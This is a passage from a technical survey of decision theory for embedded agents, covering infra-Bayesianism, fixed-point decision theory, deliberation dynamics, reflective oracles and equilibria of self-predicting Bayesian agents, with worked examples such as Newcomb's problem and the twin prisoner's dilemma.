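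A BRIA is also myopic. It takes a blue box that gives a high reward today even if doing so lowers the rewards of the next 1,000 days. To avoid this, one could treat a whole episode as a single round, or let hypotheses bid for the discounted sum of future rewards. But a hypothesis with a 100-day plan would have to account for the chance that a bad hypothesis wins the bidding on day 50 and ruins the plan.

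Selling a whole plan to one bidder causes other problems. Suppose an action leads to a coin toss and then pays 15 after heads and 5 after tails, so it is worth 10 on average. If the owner has paid 10 for the plan and must sell to anyone who offers slightly more, another bidder can wait for the toss and buy only after heads. Unless rivals drive up the price, the original owner gets about 10 after heads and 5 after tails, or 7.5 on average, so no sensible bidder will pay 10 at the start. If the owner does not have to sell, a bidder that starts rich can buy up long plans and keep better bidders out.

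### Planning for the worst environment

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel began publishing in 2020, can handle sequences of actions. According to an introduction by adamShimi, it lays the groundwork for a theory of learning when the true environment is not among the agent's hypotheses. An agent is normally in this situation when its environment contains other agents as complex as itself. Kosoy discussed infra-Bayesianism in an interview with AXRP (2021).

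The theory's hypotheses are incomplete models, like those in Kosoy's argument about XOR blackmail. Formally, each is a set of environments, and the agent values a policy by its expected utility in the worst of them. If it has several hypotheses H_1, H_2 and so on, with prior probabilities p_1, p_2 and so on, the value of a policy π is

Σ_i p_i · min_{e∈H_i} E_e[U | π],

where E_e[U | π] is the expected utility of following π in environment e.

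The minimum makes the agent cautious only about what each hypothesis does not specify. If a hypothesis allows that a meteor might kill the agent whatever it does, every policy has the same value under that hypothesis, so it does not affect which policy the agent chooses.

Kosoy and Appel represent Newcomb's predictor by including an environment for each prediction she might make. These environments alone do not connect her prediction to the agent's policy, so they also give the agent infinite utility if it ever does something she did not predict. They call this the Nirvana trick. An agent that plans for the worst will then ignore any environment in which she is wrong.

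| Policy | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box, without the trick | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Both boxes, without the trick | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| One box, with the trick | $1,000,000 | infinite | $1,000,000 |
| Both boxes, with the trick | infinite | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The trick makes the agent take one box. Without it, the agent takes both, like the cautious version of CDT that Oesterheld and Conitzer considered. The trick seemed ad hoc at first, but later versions of the mathematics no longer require adding it by hand.

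The infinite reward works only if the agent can contradict a wrong prediction. In the version with two transparent boxes, suppose the agent would take only the full box if it saw it full, but the predictor wrongly expects it to take both. She leaves the box empty, so the agent never gets to contradict her and never receives the infinite reward. The worst case therefore still includes an empty box. Handling this problem requires further changes to the theory.

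Infra-Bayesian agents also need a special rule for learning from observations. If one environment gave an observation a probability of 50% and another gave it 1%, a Bayesian would shift belief towards the first. But if an agent that plans for the worst case only scaled down the second environment's utilities to match its low probability, that environment would look like the worst case just because it had made the observation unlikely. The agent therefore also tracks the utility it expected in each environment if it had observed something else. Counting this utility makes the agent carry out the policy it would have chosen before the observation. It can thus pay in a coin-toss version of counterfactual mugging, where an EDT agent that has seen the coin refuses.

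### Traps and regret bounds

Planning for the worst does not by itself solve the problem of traps. Suppose an agent must open one of two doors. One leads to a reward of 1 in every later round, and the other leads to no reward ever again. If the good door is the left one under one hypothesis and the right one under another, any way of choosing has at least a 50% chance of picking the wrong door under at least one of them, and later learning cannot repair the loss. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a series of introductory posts, therefore treats traps together with learnability, the question of whether one agent can do nearly as well as possible under every hypothesis in a class.

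Learnable classes of hypotheses exclude traps like these doors. If the true environment belongs to one of the hypotheses in such a class, an agent that gives enough weight to future rewards obtains at least the utility that this hypothesis guarantees, minus a loss that disappears in the limit. This holds even if the agent does not know which hypothesis is right and the hypothesis describes the environment only partially.

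Regret here compares the agent's earnings with the best guarantee that the true hypothesis offers, whereas ordinary bandit theory compares them with what the untaken options contained. In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, the best guarantee is 1/2 per round, so an agent that always takes a_0 has no regret. Under the usual definition, it would have regret of 1/2 per round.

Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) gives a bandit algorithm called IUCB and proves two upper bounds on its regret of this kind, one general and one for cases in which the best option is ahead of the rest by a positive gap. It also proves lower bounds, which limit how far any algorithm could improve on these results. Bandits suit this analysis because the learner can choose any option again in the next round, so no choice is irreversible.

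*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) extends the work to problems with several steps, where an action affects which state comes next. Some of its hypotheses closely resemble those of a BRIA. In each state, such a hypothesis recommends one action and predicts nothing about the others. For the recommended action, it guarantees only that

E[r + f(next state)] ≥ c,

where r is the immediate reward, f assigns a value to each possible next state, and c is a constant. This is a promise about one action that includes its later consequences, which a BRIA ignores. By October 2026, *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) had taken up the separate question of how much computation learning in such bandits requires.

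*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (May 2026) indicates how much reward an agent can lose through this caution. It reports an experiment comparing infra-Bayesian and ordinary Bayesian agents on a bandit with two options. In a safe world, each option gives a reward of 1 with some fixed probability and 0 otherwise. In a risky world, the option that gives 1 more often also has a small chance of giving −1,000. Even a 0.1% chance lowers that option's average reward by a full point, which makes it worse than the other option.

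The infra-Bayesian agent chooses the action with the best worst-case value, given its uncertainty about the risky world, which protects it when that world is real. But in relatively safe settings, its regret was substantially higher than the classical agents', because it kept allowing for a catastrophe that seldom or never happened.

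## Choosing among self-fulfilling beliefs, 2018 to 2023

A BRIA chooses among actions, though it forms no estimates for the ones it rejects. Garrabrant suggested a decision method in which the agent chooses only what to believe. *When wishful thinking works*, a 2018 post that credits him with the idea, gives the example of a patient who takes a placebo. The pill will cure her if she believes it will, even if she knows it is a placebo. She will be right whether or not she expects a cure. She therefore can't use evidence to choose between the two beliefs, and may as well hold the one that makes her well.

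### When a belief makes itself true

Suppose an agent has to assign probabilities to propositions whose truth may depend on those probabilities. Let f map each probability distribution the agent might adopt to the probabilities that would then be correct. The agent's beliefs are accurate only if it adopts a fixed point of f, which is a distribution p such that f(p) = p.

If f is continuous, it has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem, which also guarantees that a logical inductor can find its prices. For a single proposition, let x be the agent's probability and f(x) the correct probability given that belief. The graph of f starts on or above the diagonal y = x at x = 0 and ends on or below it at x = 1, so an unbroken graph must meet the diagonal somewhere. If f(x) = 1 − x, for example, they meet only at x = 0.5.

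A function that jumps may have no fixed point. Consider the sentence "the agent gives this sentence a probability below 0.5". It is true if x is below 0.5 and false otherwise, so f(x) drops from 1 to 0 at 0.5 and never equals x. Kakutani's theorem, which also underlies the reflective oracles of the next section, allows f to have a set of values at one point. If we fill the gap in the graph with a vertical line, f(0.5) includes every number from 0 to 1. Then 0.5 counts as a fixed point because it is one of the values of f(0.5). A belief of 0.5 is accurate if the agent's probability has a tiny random error unknown to the agent. The probability then falls below 0.5 about half the time, so the sentence is true about half the time.

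When f has several fixed points, the post recommends the one with the highest expected utility. Sometimes there is only one. Suppose a climber's chance of finishing a route is 0.2 + 0.5x, where x is her confidence that she will finish. The only fixed point is 0.4. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) cites Banach's theorem that a function has exactly one fixed point if it shrinks every distance by at least some fixed proportion. The theorem applies here because the climber's function halves every distance.

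The climber would have a better chance, 0.7, if she were certain of success, though that belief would be inaccurate. According to the 2018 post, she cannot get this chance by choosing to be certain. If she adopts the belief because it gives her a chance of 0.7, she really believes that her chance is 0.7. That belief gives her a chance of only 0.55, and if she accepts this figure, her chance falls to 0.475, and so on towards 0.4. This argument assumes that her performance depends on the belief she acts on, so it does not apply to a climber who can deceive herself.

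### FixDT

Demski's *FixDT* (2023) develops the idea into a decision theory, whose name is short for "fixed-point decision theory". A Bayesian patient who starts with a prior either happens to believe in the placebo or does not, and she has no opportunity to choose. A FixDT agent instead starts with a map b from distributions to distributions. This is its own opinion about f: b(p) contains the probabilities that it thinks would be correct if it adopted p. The agent then adopts

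the p with the highest E_p[U], among all p for which b(p) = p,

where E_p[U] is the expected utility under p. An ordinary prior is the special case in which b returns the same distribution for every input. It has one fixed point and leaves nothing to choose.

Demski requires b to be continuous, which he regards as a limit on the agent's self-knowledge. For the sentence about its own probability, b might fall from 1 at x = 0.49 to 0 at x = 0.5, and the agent would then settle on a probability of about 0.495.

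One can combine several maps by taking a weighted average of their outputs. Suppose one map encodes only that X has probability 1/5, and another only that X and Y have the same truth value. Each adjusts a distribution just enough to fit its own information. A distribution that already fits both is a fixed point of any weighted average of the two. The weights can rise and fall with experience, like the wealth of traders in a logical inductor.

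### An arm that moves as expected

FixDT turns beliefs into actions by connecting the agent's motors to its probabilities. Suppose a robot's arm takes the $10 bill if it goes up and the $5 bill if it goes down. Let x be the probability the robot assigns to the arm going up. The result depends on how the robot's builder has wired the arm.

| Response of the arm | Probability that it goes up | Fixed points | Expected winnings |
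|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the belief | x | Every x from 0 to 1 | 5 + 5x dollars |
| Exaggerates the belief | 3x² − 2x³ | 0, 0.5 and 1 | $5, $7.50 and $10 |
| Opposes the belief | 1 − x | 0.5 | $7.50 |

A robot that knows the wiring of either of the first two arms adopts the belief x = 1 and gets the $10. If an arm copies the robot's beliefs, choosing the best fixed point always gives the same result as choosing the action with the highest expected utility. If an arm opposes them, the only consistent belief is a mixed one, so the robot gets each bill half the time and has no decision to make.

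FixDT doesn't need a list of available actions, because it counts anything in the world that responds to the agent's probabilities as an action. Demski compares his own typing with a general's orders, since his fingers respond to what he expects them to type, just as the troops respond to where the general expects them to go.

The robot compares whole beliefs. In one, the arm certainly goes down and the robot gets $5, and in the other, the arm certainly goes up and the robot gets $10. Each belief is consistent and has an ordinary expected utility, so the robot never has to condition on an event to which it gives probability zero. But it still needs an opinion about what would be true if it believed something else. A mistake in b can therefore keep the robot from getting the $10, just as a false belief about the action itself could.

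FixDT can take one box even when the predictor knows only what the agent knows. Suppose the agent believes it will take one box with probability p, the predictor fills the opaque box with that same probability, and the agent then takes one box with probability p. Every p is then a fixed point, with an expected utility of 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p) dollars, which is highest at p = 1. LIEDT takes both boxes here because it compares the actions at the current value of p, whereas FixDT compares different values of p. FixDT's choice need not be ratifiable. Demski leaves open what an agent should do if the world responds to the map b itself, and how to make a FixDT agent updateless.

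Self-fulfilling beliefs are more dangerous for an agent that relies on proofs. *On decision-prediction fixed points*, a short forum post, points out that Löb's theorem applies to them. If the agent's beliefs that it will take the $5 and that it will take the $10 were both provably self-fulfilling, it could prove both and contradict itself. The post suggests that an agent using a logical inductor reaches these conclusions only eventually and can choose among them in the meantime. In FixDT, both beliefs can be self-fulfilling without contradiction because the agent adopts only one.

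### What experience can teach

The robot in the table knew how its arm worked. Demski wants an agent to be able to learn this for itself, but he gives informal reasons to doubt that a FixDT agent can. The robot observes only whether the arm goes up, not the probability that it will. It can still give more weight to maps that would have corrected its belief in the right direction. If x is 0.5 and one map returns 1/3, that map gains weight when the arm goes down. But at a true fixed point, the accurate map leaves the belief unchanged, so it gains no weight.

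Suppose the arm exaggerates the robot's beliefs, and b is a mixture of the accurate map and a false one, x/2, which pulls every belief halfway to 0. If the false map has more than 20% of the weight, the mixture's only fixed point is 0. The robot then expects the arm to go down, and it does. Both maps predicted this perfectly, so neither gains weight, and the robot takes the $5 forever. The false map survives because it makes no error at the one belief the robot adopts, whereas Garrabrant's rich trader survived because the market cancelled its false bets. Demski considers BRIAs perhaps the best remedy for the rich trader's strategy, but he has no proposal for combining them with FixDT.

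If the false map instead has only 10% of the weight, the mixture has another fixed point at about 0.94, which the robot adopts because it expects more money there. The arm then goes up about 99% of the time, while the false map predicted 47%, so the accurate map gains weight and the robot's belief moves closer to 1.

A fixed point is attractive if beliefs near it produce results that are even nearer. For this arm, 0 and 1 are attractive and 0.5 is repulsive. If the robot believes 0.51, the arm goes up 51.5% of the time, so the results push the belief further from 0.5. Demski expects agents to be able to learn attractive fixed points but not repulsive ones. An arm that exactly copies the robot's beliefs has fixed points that are neither attractive nor repulsive, which also makes it hard to learn to use.

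An attractive fixed point can be a bad one. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues describe a newspaper's AI that publishes a probability x that a bank will suffer a run. Readers respond by withdrawing money, so the actual probability is

x − 1.5(x − 0.1)(x − 0.6)(x − 0.9).

The fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, and only 0.6 is repulsive. If the AI repeatedly replaces its forecast with the resulting probability, it ends up at 0.1 when it starts below 0.6 and at 0.9 when it starts above. A FixDT agent that knew the formula and wanted to prevent bank runs would choose 0.1. Oesterheld and colleagues think it may be safer to let the starting point determine the forecast, because the AI then does not select forecasts to steer the world towards a goal.

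Demski considers two ways to make good fixed points attractive, both inspired by active inference, a theory in which an agent's expectations lean towards success. First, the motor could make the better action more likely than the agent believes. But the motor would need information about which action is better, and so would be making part of the decision. Second, the agent could bias its own probabilities. Demski imagines a news network that keeps finding about 5% more bank runs than it honestly forecast, and so keeps raising its forecasts. Its executives cut the published figures by 10% to stop the rise. This may fail because viewers can add the 10% back, and the published figures are no longer accurate probabilities.

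A reviewer of Demski's post saw nothing wrong with settling for attractive fixed points and sketched how an agent could learn to use them. The agent observes two devices, one that responds to its beliefs and one that behaves like a fair coin, but does not know which is which. It gives weight to both hypotheses and adopts an attractive fixed point of the mixture. Over time, the responsive device shows a bias in the direction the agent chose, while the other still looks like a fair coin. The agent shifts weight to the correct hypothesis and gains control of the responsive device. The sketch does not work for repulsive fixed points.

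### Beliefs the agent cannot try out

FixDT limits how an agent stuck at a bad fixed point can experiment. LIEDT can take the $10 in an exploratory round even while believing it worthless, but the robot stuck at x = 0 cannot adopt x = 1 as an experiment, because according to its own map this belief would be false. Demski concludes that exploration within the fixed-point rule can never confirm a fixed point that the agent does not already believe in.

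A commenter replied that every agent leaves some possibilities untested. For example, doing a handstand under a full moon with a burning banknote between one's toes might bring about utopia, but nobody will try it and find out. Demski accepted the comparison and said the difficulty counts against FixDT only in the sense that FixDT would be nicer without it.

The commenter also argued that an agent can generalize from beliefs it has tried to beliefs it has not. Each trial changes b, and the new b may have new fixed points to try. The agent might find even a repulsive fixed point this way. Suppose b returns less than 0.4 at 0.4 and more than 0.6 at 0.6. Since b is continuous, it has a fixed point between 0.4 and 0.6. The agent can adopt that belief, see whether the results fall above or below it, and revise b until the estimate is accurate.

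Demski doubted this, because a trader who holds the market at a repulsive fixed point cannot expect a reliable profit and will eventually go broke. The commenter countered that once the agent adopts a true fixed point, any map that predicts something else there is wrong and should lose weight. Neither gave a full proof, and the counterargument requires the agent to reach the fixed point or come close. The robot stuck at 0 gets no evidence about higher beliefs, since both of its maps fit everything it sees. It can escape only if its mixture contains another map with enough weight to make a higher belief consistent.

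### Deliberating step by step

Philosophers had already studied agents whose beliefs about their own choices change as they deliberate. The best-known account is Brian Skyrms's *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation*. His agent starts with a probability for each action and uses these probabilities as evidence about the world. It calculates each action's expected utility, then averages these utilities, weighted by the current probabilities. According to *Deliberation Dynamics*, an online simulator of the process, the agent then shifts probability towards actions whose expected utility is above this average. The new probabilities change the expected utilities, so it calculates again. It stops when it is certain of one action or when no action has an expected utility above the average.

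In Newcomb's problem with the equally informed predictor, taking both boxes looks $1,000 better at every step, so the probability of taking one box falls to zero. FixDT instead chooses a probability of 1.

The two methods can also disagree about a mixed choice. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, uses a version of that problem in which survival is worth 10 and fleeing to Aleppo costs 1. Suppose Death goes to Damascus with the same probability q that the agent gives to staying there. The expected utilities are

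staying: 10(1 − q),

fleeing: 9q − (1 − q) = 10q − 1.

Staying looks better when q is below 0.55 and fleeing looks better when it is above, so Skyrms's agent settles at 0.55, where it expects 4.5 from either action. If a FixDT agent acts as it believes it will, every q is a fixed point, with an expected utility of −1 + 21q − 20q². This reaches its maximum of 4.5125 at q = 0.525. Staying looks half a point better than fleeing at that belief, but the FixDT agent does not raise q, because Death would then go to Damascus more often.

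The outcome of step-by-step deliberation can also depend on exactly how the agent updates its beliefs. Khan studies a version by Huttegger in which an agent following EDT also revises its beliefs about the connection between its actions and the state of the world as it deliberates. In Newcomb's problem, such an agent always ends up taking both boxes. In Death in Damascus, its conclusion depends on the exact path of these revisions.

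Demski considers Skyrms's approach quite different from FixDT. A FixDT agent can search the whole set of fixed points and pick the best, while an agent that approaches a fixed point step by step has less opportunity to compare them. For example, if the robot with the exaggerating arm starts at 0.4 and repeatedly replaces its belief with the probability that the belief produces, it moves to 0.352, then to about 0.28, and ends up at 0 with the $5. A FixDT agent that knew the same wiring would choose 1.

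## Bayesian agents that predict their own actions, 2015 to 2025

An ordinary Bayesian agent's prior can cover its own future actions as well as the rest of the world, though the agent cannot choose among self-fulfilling beliefs as a FixDT agent can. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes agents of this kind that act repeatedly. Such an agent can treat an action both as something it chooses and as evidence about its situation. For example, looking at cat pictures online is a way to procrastinate, but it may also be a sign of bad air in the room.

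### Evidential and causal values over time

At each step, the agent takes an action a and then observes a percept e, which has utility u(e). The agent starts with a model μ that assigns probabilities to percepts, to the agent's own actions and to a hidden state s. The agent never observes s directly, but s can influence both its actions and its percepts.

For a single decision, EDT and CDT calculate the probability of a percept as follows:

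EDT: P(e | a) = Σ_s P(e | s, a) · P(s | a)

CDT: P(e | do(a)) = Σ_s P(e | s, a) · P(s).

Here do(a) means setting the action, as in Pearl's causal graphs. The two formulas differ only in the last factor, where the action changes the agent's belief about the hidden state under EDT but not under CDT.

To extend this to many steps, let h be the history of actions and percepts so far. The value of taking a after h is

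evidential: V(h, a) = Σ_e μ(e | h, a) · [u(e) + V(h, a, e)]

causal: V(h, a) = Σ_e μ(e | h, do(a)) · [u(e) + V(h, a, e)].

Here V(h, a, e) is the value of continuing with the agent's policy after it has taken a and received e. The agent has a fixed lifetime, so this value is zero after the last step, and the agent can compute earlier values by working backwards from there. The fixed lifetime also keeps the agent from abandoning a planned action merely because its planning horizon has moved.

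Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference between evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) with a version of the smoking lesion problem. A parasite makes its hosts ill and also attracts them to cats, and the agent must decide whether to pet a kitten. Suppose that half of all agents have the parasite, which lowers their utility by 10, and that petting the kitten adds 1. An infected agent pets it with probability 0.8 and an uninfected one with probability 0.2. Under EDT, the probability of infection is 0.8 if the agent pets the kitten and 0.2 if it refuses. Petting is therefore worth 1 − 8 = −7 and refusing is worth −2, so the agent refuses. Under CDT, the probability is 0.5 either way. Petting is worth 1 − 5 = −4 and refusing is worth −5, so the agent pets the kitten.

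EDT has a second natural extension, in which the agent conditions on its whole policy instead of only its next action. An agent that plans to refuse every kitten it meets next year could then take this plan as evidence today that it is healthy. CDT has only one extension because causes come before their effects, so intervening on a later action does not change the probability of an earlier percept.

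The evidential formula divides by the probability of the action, so Everitt and colleagues require the model to assign every action a positive probability in every hidden state. They also assume the agent's actual policy is deterministic. The model of the agent is therefore inaccurate, which they accept because they want to study planning rather than errors in the model.

### The grain of truth

An agent that has to learn its model needs a list of hypotheses, preferably including a true one. Including a true one is difficult when the world contains other agents that are learning too. Suppose two Bayesian players each have a list of policies the other might follow. Player 1 works out her best policy, which may be missing from player 2's list. Adding it changes player 2's beliefs and possibly his best policy, which may now be missing from player 1's list. Adding that policy changes player 1's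 beliefs, and so on.

A prior has a grain of truth if it gives positive probability to the process that in fact generates the agent's observations. A slightly more general version requires a constant C > 0 such that, for every history h,

(probability of h under the agent's beliefs) ≥ C × (true probability of h).

If this condition holds, a 1962 theorem by Blackwell and Dubins guarantees that the agent's predictions of the entire future converge to the true probabilities. The theorem does not require the world to repeat itself or stay the same, so it applies even if other agents keep changing their behaviour.

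When AIXI faces another AIXI, its hypotheses do not include the true environment. It considers only environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, with estimates that never decrease, and no program can approximate AIXI's own behaviour in this way. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes the remedy as a fixed point, meaning a class of hypotheses that already contains the agents who reason about it.

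### Reflective oracles

A halting oracle answers questions about ordinary programs, but an agent that consults the oracle is no longer an ordinary program. The oracle therefore does not provide a class that includes the agents using it. A stronger oracle could answer questions about those agents, but not about agents that use the stronger oracle.

A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that may consult the same oracle. Given a program M, an input x and a number p, the oracle answers yes if M outputs 1 on x with probability greater than p, and no if the probability is less than p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

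The random answers prevent a version of the liar paradox. Consider a program that asks whether it will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then does the opposite of what the answer implies:

1. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always outputs 0. Its probability of outputting 1 is then zero, so the answer is false.
2. If the oracle always answers no, the program always outputs 1, so this answer is false as well.
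3. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2. The oracle may answer at random in this case, so there is no contradiction.

A logical inductor keeps the probability of a similar sentence near the threshold. In 2015, Benja Fallenstein and colleagues used Kakutani's theorem to prove that the oracle's answers to all such questions can be consistent at once.

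Some programs may run forever, so their probabilities of outputting 0 and 1 add up to less than 1. If a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever, the oracle treats its probability of outputting 1 as some fixed number between 0.3 and 0.5. An agent can find this number to any precision by querying the oracle with different values of p. It can therefore calculate a Bayesian average over all programs that use the oracle. The agent is itself such a program, so its prior contains a grain of truth even when it interacts with other agents of the same kind.

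No program can compute a reflective oracle. If a program could, an agent's predictions would also be computable, and a simple program could use them to always output the bit that the agent considered less likely. The agent would never learn to predict this program, even though the program would be one of its hypotheses. But Leike and colleagues showed in 2016 that some reflective oracles are limit computable, which means that a program can produce guesses that converge to each of the oracle's answer probabilities, though we may never know how close the current guess is.

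### A test environment for counterfactual beliefs

Accurate self-prediction does not determine what an agent should believe about an action it will not take. Stiennon's 2018 test environment isolates this problem by giving the agent an accurate prior and then an observation that may reveal too much.

1. With a small probability ε, the environment selects an action at random for the agent to explore.
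2. The agent receives an observation, which may reveal whether it will explore. It also receives a prior over exploration, observations, actions and utilities.
3. For each action, the agent reports a probability distribution over the utility it would get.
4. If the agent is exploring, it takes the selected action. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest expected utility according to its own report.

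The prior has to describe the agent correctly, but the agent's behaviour depends on the prior. The environment therefore uses a fixed point, of which there may be several. An agent succeeds if, at every fixed point, it gets high utility and its report about the action it takes is accurate.

In a version of the 5-and-10 problem where the observation reveals whether the agent is exploring, an agent could condition on everything it observes and assign a value of 0 to any action that then has probability zero. At one fixed point, this agent always takes the $5 when it is not exploring. Once it learns that it is not exploring, taking the $10 has probability zero, so it reports a value of 0 for the $10 and takes the $5. Its report about the $5 is accurate. At another fixed point, it takes the $10, but it fails the test because it has to do well at both fixed points.

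An agent that ignores the observation avoids this failure, because exploration gives both bills positive probability in the prior. But it would also ignore an observation that reveals which of two cups hides a prize. The observation in Stiennon's simple environment represents the later stages of a logical inductor, and he hoped that a general solution in that environment would also work for logical inductors.

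The environment can include a troll that punishes exploratory crossings, because the utility can depend on the observation as well as the action. The original Troll Bridge problem has no counterpart in this setting, because the agent uses only probabilities and Löb's theorem applies to proofs.

### Predicting actions and percepts together

Meulemans, Nasser and their colleagues, most of them at Google, combine the evidential agents of 2015 with a prior that has a grain of truth. Each hypothesis of their embedded Bayesian agents is a universe, which gives probabilities for the agent's actions as well as its percepts. If w(λ | h) is the probability of universe λ after history h, the agent updates on its own action a by

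w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) · λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h),

where ρ(a | h) is the average probability of the action over all universes. It then predicts the next percept by

ρ(e | h, a) = Σ_λ w(λ | h, a) · λ(e | h, a).

When the agent conditions on an action, it gives more weight to universes that made that action likely, and this can change what it expects from the rest of the world. The agent takes the action with the highest value under these conditional predictions, as in the evidential formula above. Meulemans and colleagues call this policy the embedded best response.

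This can lead an agent to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma with the earlier payoffs (2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 3 for defecting alone). Suppose there are two equally probable universes. Both players cooperate with probability 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second, choosing independently within each universe. If the agent cooperates, the probability of the first universe rises to 0.9, and the other player cooperates with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the agent defects, the other player cooperates with probability only 0.18. The agent therefore expects 2 × 0.82 = 1.64 from cooperating and 3 × 0.18 + 0.82 = 1.36 from defecting, so it cooperates.

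A causal agent would hold the probabilities of the two universes fixed, so it would expect the other player to cooperate half the time whatever it did. It would defect because it would expect a payoff of 2 from defecting and 1 from cooperating.

Meulemans and colleagues call the connection between the agent's policy and the rest of the universe functional similarity, and they measure it by

log [ w(λ) / (w(π) · w(ν)) ],

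where π is the agent's policy in universe λ and ν is everything else. The measure is zero if the agent regards the two as independent. If it is zero for every universe, the embedded agent behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent that predicts only percepts.

They argue that a prior favouring simple universes will never treat the two as entirely independent. A universe with two copies of one program takes roughly half as long to describe as a universe with two unrelated programs of the same size. Agents can also be similar because they share an origin or have found the same solution to a problem.

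### Twins who do not know they are twins

In the simplest twin prisoner's dilemma, the agent has proof that the other player runs the same program. Meulemans and colleagues also consider two identical agents that must discover this by playing repeatedly. Each cares only about the current round, so fear of later punishment gives neither a reason to cooperate.

Each agent gives probability α to the hypothesis that the other player is an exact copy. With the remaining probability, it thinks the other player's policy is an independent draw from a common list. In the first round, cooperating is better if α is above 1/2. If α is lower, both agents defect, but their matching moves are evidence that they are copies. Let m_k be the prior probability that a policy from the list defects in the first k rounds against a player who also defects. After k rounds of mutual defection, the probability that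 the other player is a copy has risen to

α / (α + (1 − α) · m_k).

The agents switch to cooperation once this number exceeds 1/2, and then cooperate forever. If α = 0.2, they switch when m_k falls below 0.25. But m_k may never fall that far, because the list includes policies that always defect. If m_k converges to 0.2, agents with α = 0.2 eventually cooperate, while agents with α = 0.1 defect forever because their threshold is about 0.11. Identical BRIAs also learn to cooperate, though they do it by testing hypotheses that promise rewards.

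### Equilibria of belief

The agents in this example end up with policies and beliefs that fit together, which Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium. It has two conditions:

- Each agent's policy is an embedded best response to its own beliefs.
- Each agent's beliefs give the correct probabilities for the histories that the agents' actual policies produce.

In the approximate version, the beliefs may differ from the true probabilities by at most ε in total variation distance, the largest difference between the believed and true probabilities of any event.

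Embedded agents provably converge to such equilibria in repeated games where every player sees all the moves and knows her own payoffs, provided that each agent's prior has a grain of truth and gives every history and every possible next action a positive probability. For any ε > 0, there is then a time after which, with probability above 1 − ε, the agents' policies and beliefs form an approximate equilibrium for the rest of the game. In more general environments, where players may see different things and do not know how rewards arise, the agents converge to a related equilibrium that allows for their private information.

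The grain of truth assumption is demanding here because the true universe includes the agent. Changing the agent's prior may change its policy, and therefore the true universe. The prior must therefore give weight to the behaviour it will produce. The prior in the twin example does so because the list includes every policy the agents could follow.

### What the agents believe about untaken actions

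Meulemans and colleagues call the requirement of positive probability a grain of uncertainty. Adding a single universe with completely random actions and percepts satisfies it. This keeps every conditional prediction defined but does not make predictions about untaken actions accurate.

Suppose an agent playing the 5-and-10 problem has only two hypotheses. Under the first, it always takes the $5 and gets five dollars. Under the second, it picks a bill by tossing a coin, and the $10 bill is almost always worthless. The second hypothesis also gives every other result a small probability, so no history is impossible. When the agent considers taking the $10, it rules out the first hypothesis and expects almost nothing, so it takes the $5. This is what the first hypothesis predicted, so that hypothesis gains probability every round. The prior has both a grain of truth and a grain of uncertainty,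 but the agent never learns that the $10 is worth ten dollars.

Planning further ahead would not help, because the agent expects to learn nothing useful by trying the $10. Its belief about taking the $10 is the same kind of spurious counterfactual that Garrabrant's rich trader produced. The convergence theorem does not rule out such beliefs, because it covers only predictions about histories that can occur.

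In the limit, the agent's remaining uncertainty about its own actions can disappear, and the ratio formula for conditional probability is then undefined for the actions the agent is certain not to take. Meulemans and colleagues handle these cases by treating the agent's beliefs as the limit of a sequence of beliefs that give every action a positive probability. They call this a conditional completion.

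The sequence used for the twin prisoner's dilemma has both players cooperate with probability 1 − δ and both defect with probability δ, where δ shrinks to zero. At every step in the sequence, the probability that the other player defects if the agent does is δ/δ = 1. In the limit, the agent is certain of mutual cooperation but still expects a payoff of only 1 from defecting, so it cooperates.

Another sequence with the same limit leads to the opposite choice. It assigns the probability δ instead to the outcome in which the agent defects and the other player cooperates. The agent again becomes certain of mutual cooperation, but it now expects a payoff of 3 from defecting. As with a logical inductor's two tiny prices, the choice depends on a ratio that the agent's experience does not determine.

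Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any environment with several agents, and any deterministic policies those agents might follow, there are beliefs that make the policies a subjective embedded equilibrium. An agent can follow even a very bad policy if it expects any departure from it to turn out worse, as AIXI does in Leike and Hutter's example. In the general setting, the same result holds for ordinary Bayesian agents that predict only percepts.

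False beliefs do less damage to ordinary Bayesian agents in repeated games with known payoffs and visible moves. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that any play such agents can sustain with subjective beliefs also occurs in some Nash equilibrium, where each player's policy is best given what the others actually do. This result does not extend to embedded agents. Two unrelated programs could each cooperate because it believed the other would defect if it did. Their beliefs would fit every move they saw, even if either could have got a payoff of 3 by defecting.

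Meulemans and colleagues define an embedded equilibrium to judge such cases from outside. In this equilibrium, all the agents use the same distribution to fill in the results of actions with probability zero. The distribution describes how the agents' policies depend on one another, for instance because they are copies. If all the agents have the same beliefs, their play in a repeated game comes close to that of an approximate embedded equilibrium. But the definition takes the common distribution as given and does not require the agents to learn it by trying the zero-probability actions.

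Meulemans and colleagues conclude that the agents need exploration to correct false beliefs of this kind. An agent with a broad prior will sometimes explore to gain information, but often not enough to overcome such a fear. For future work, they suggest adapting Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts as if it were true.

### From finite models to universal ones

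The agents of Everitt and colleagues are computable if a program can calculate their model's probabilities. Their lifetime and their sets of actions and percepts are finite, so they can evaluate every possible plan, though this soon becomes impractical. An embedded agent with finitely many computable universes and a finite planning horizon is computable for the same reason.

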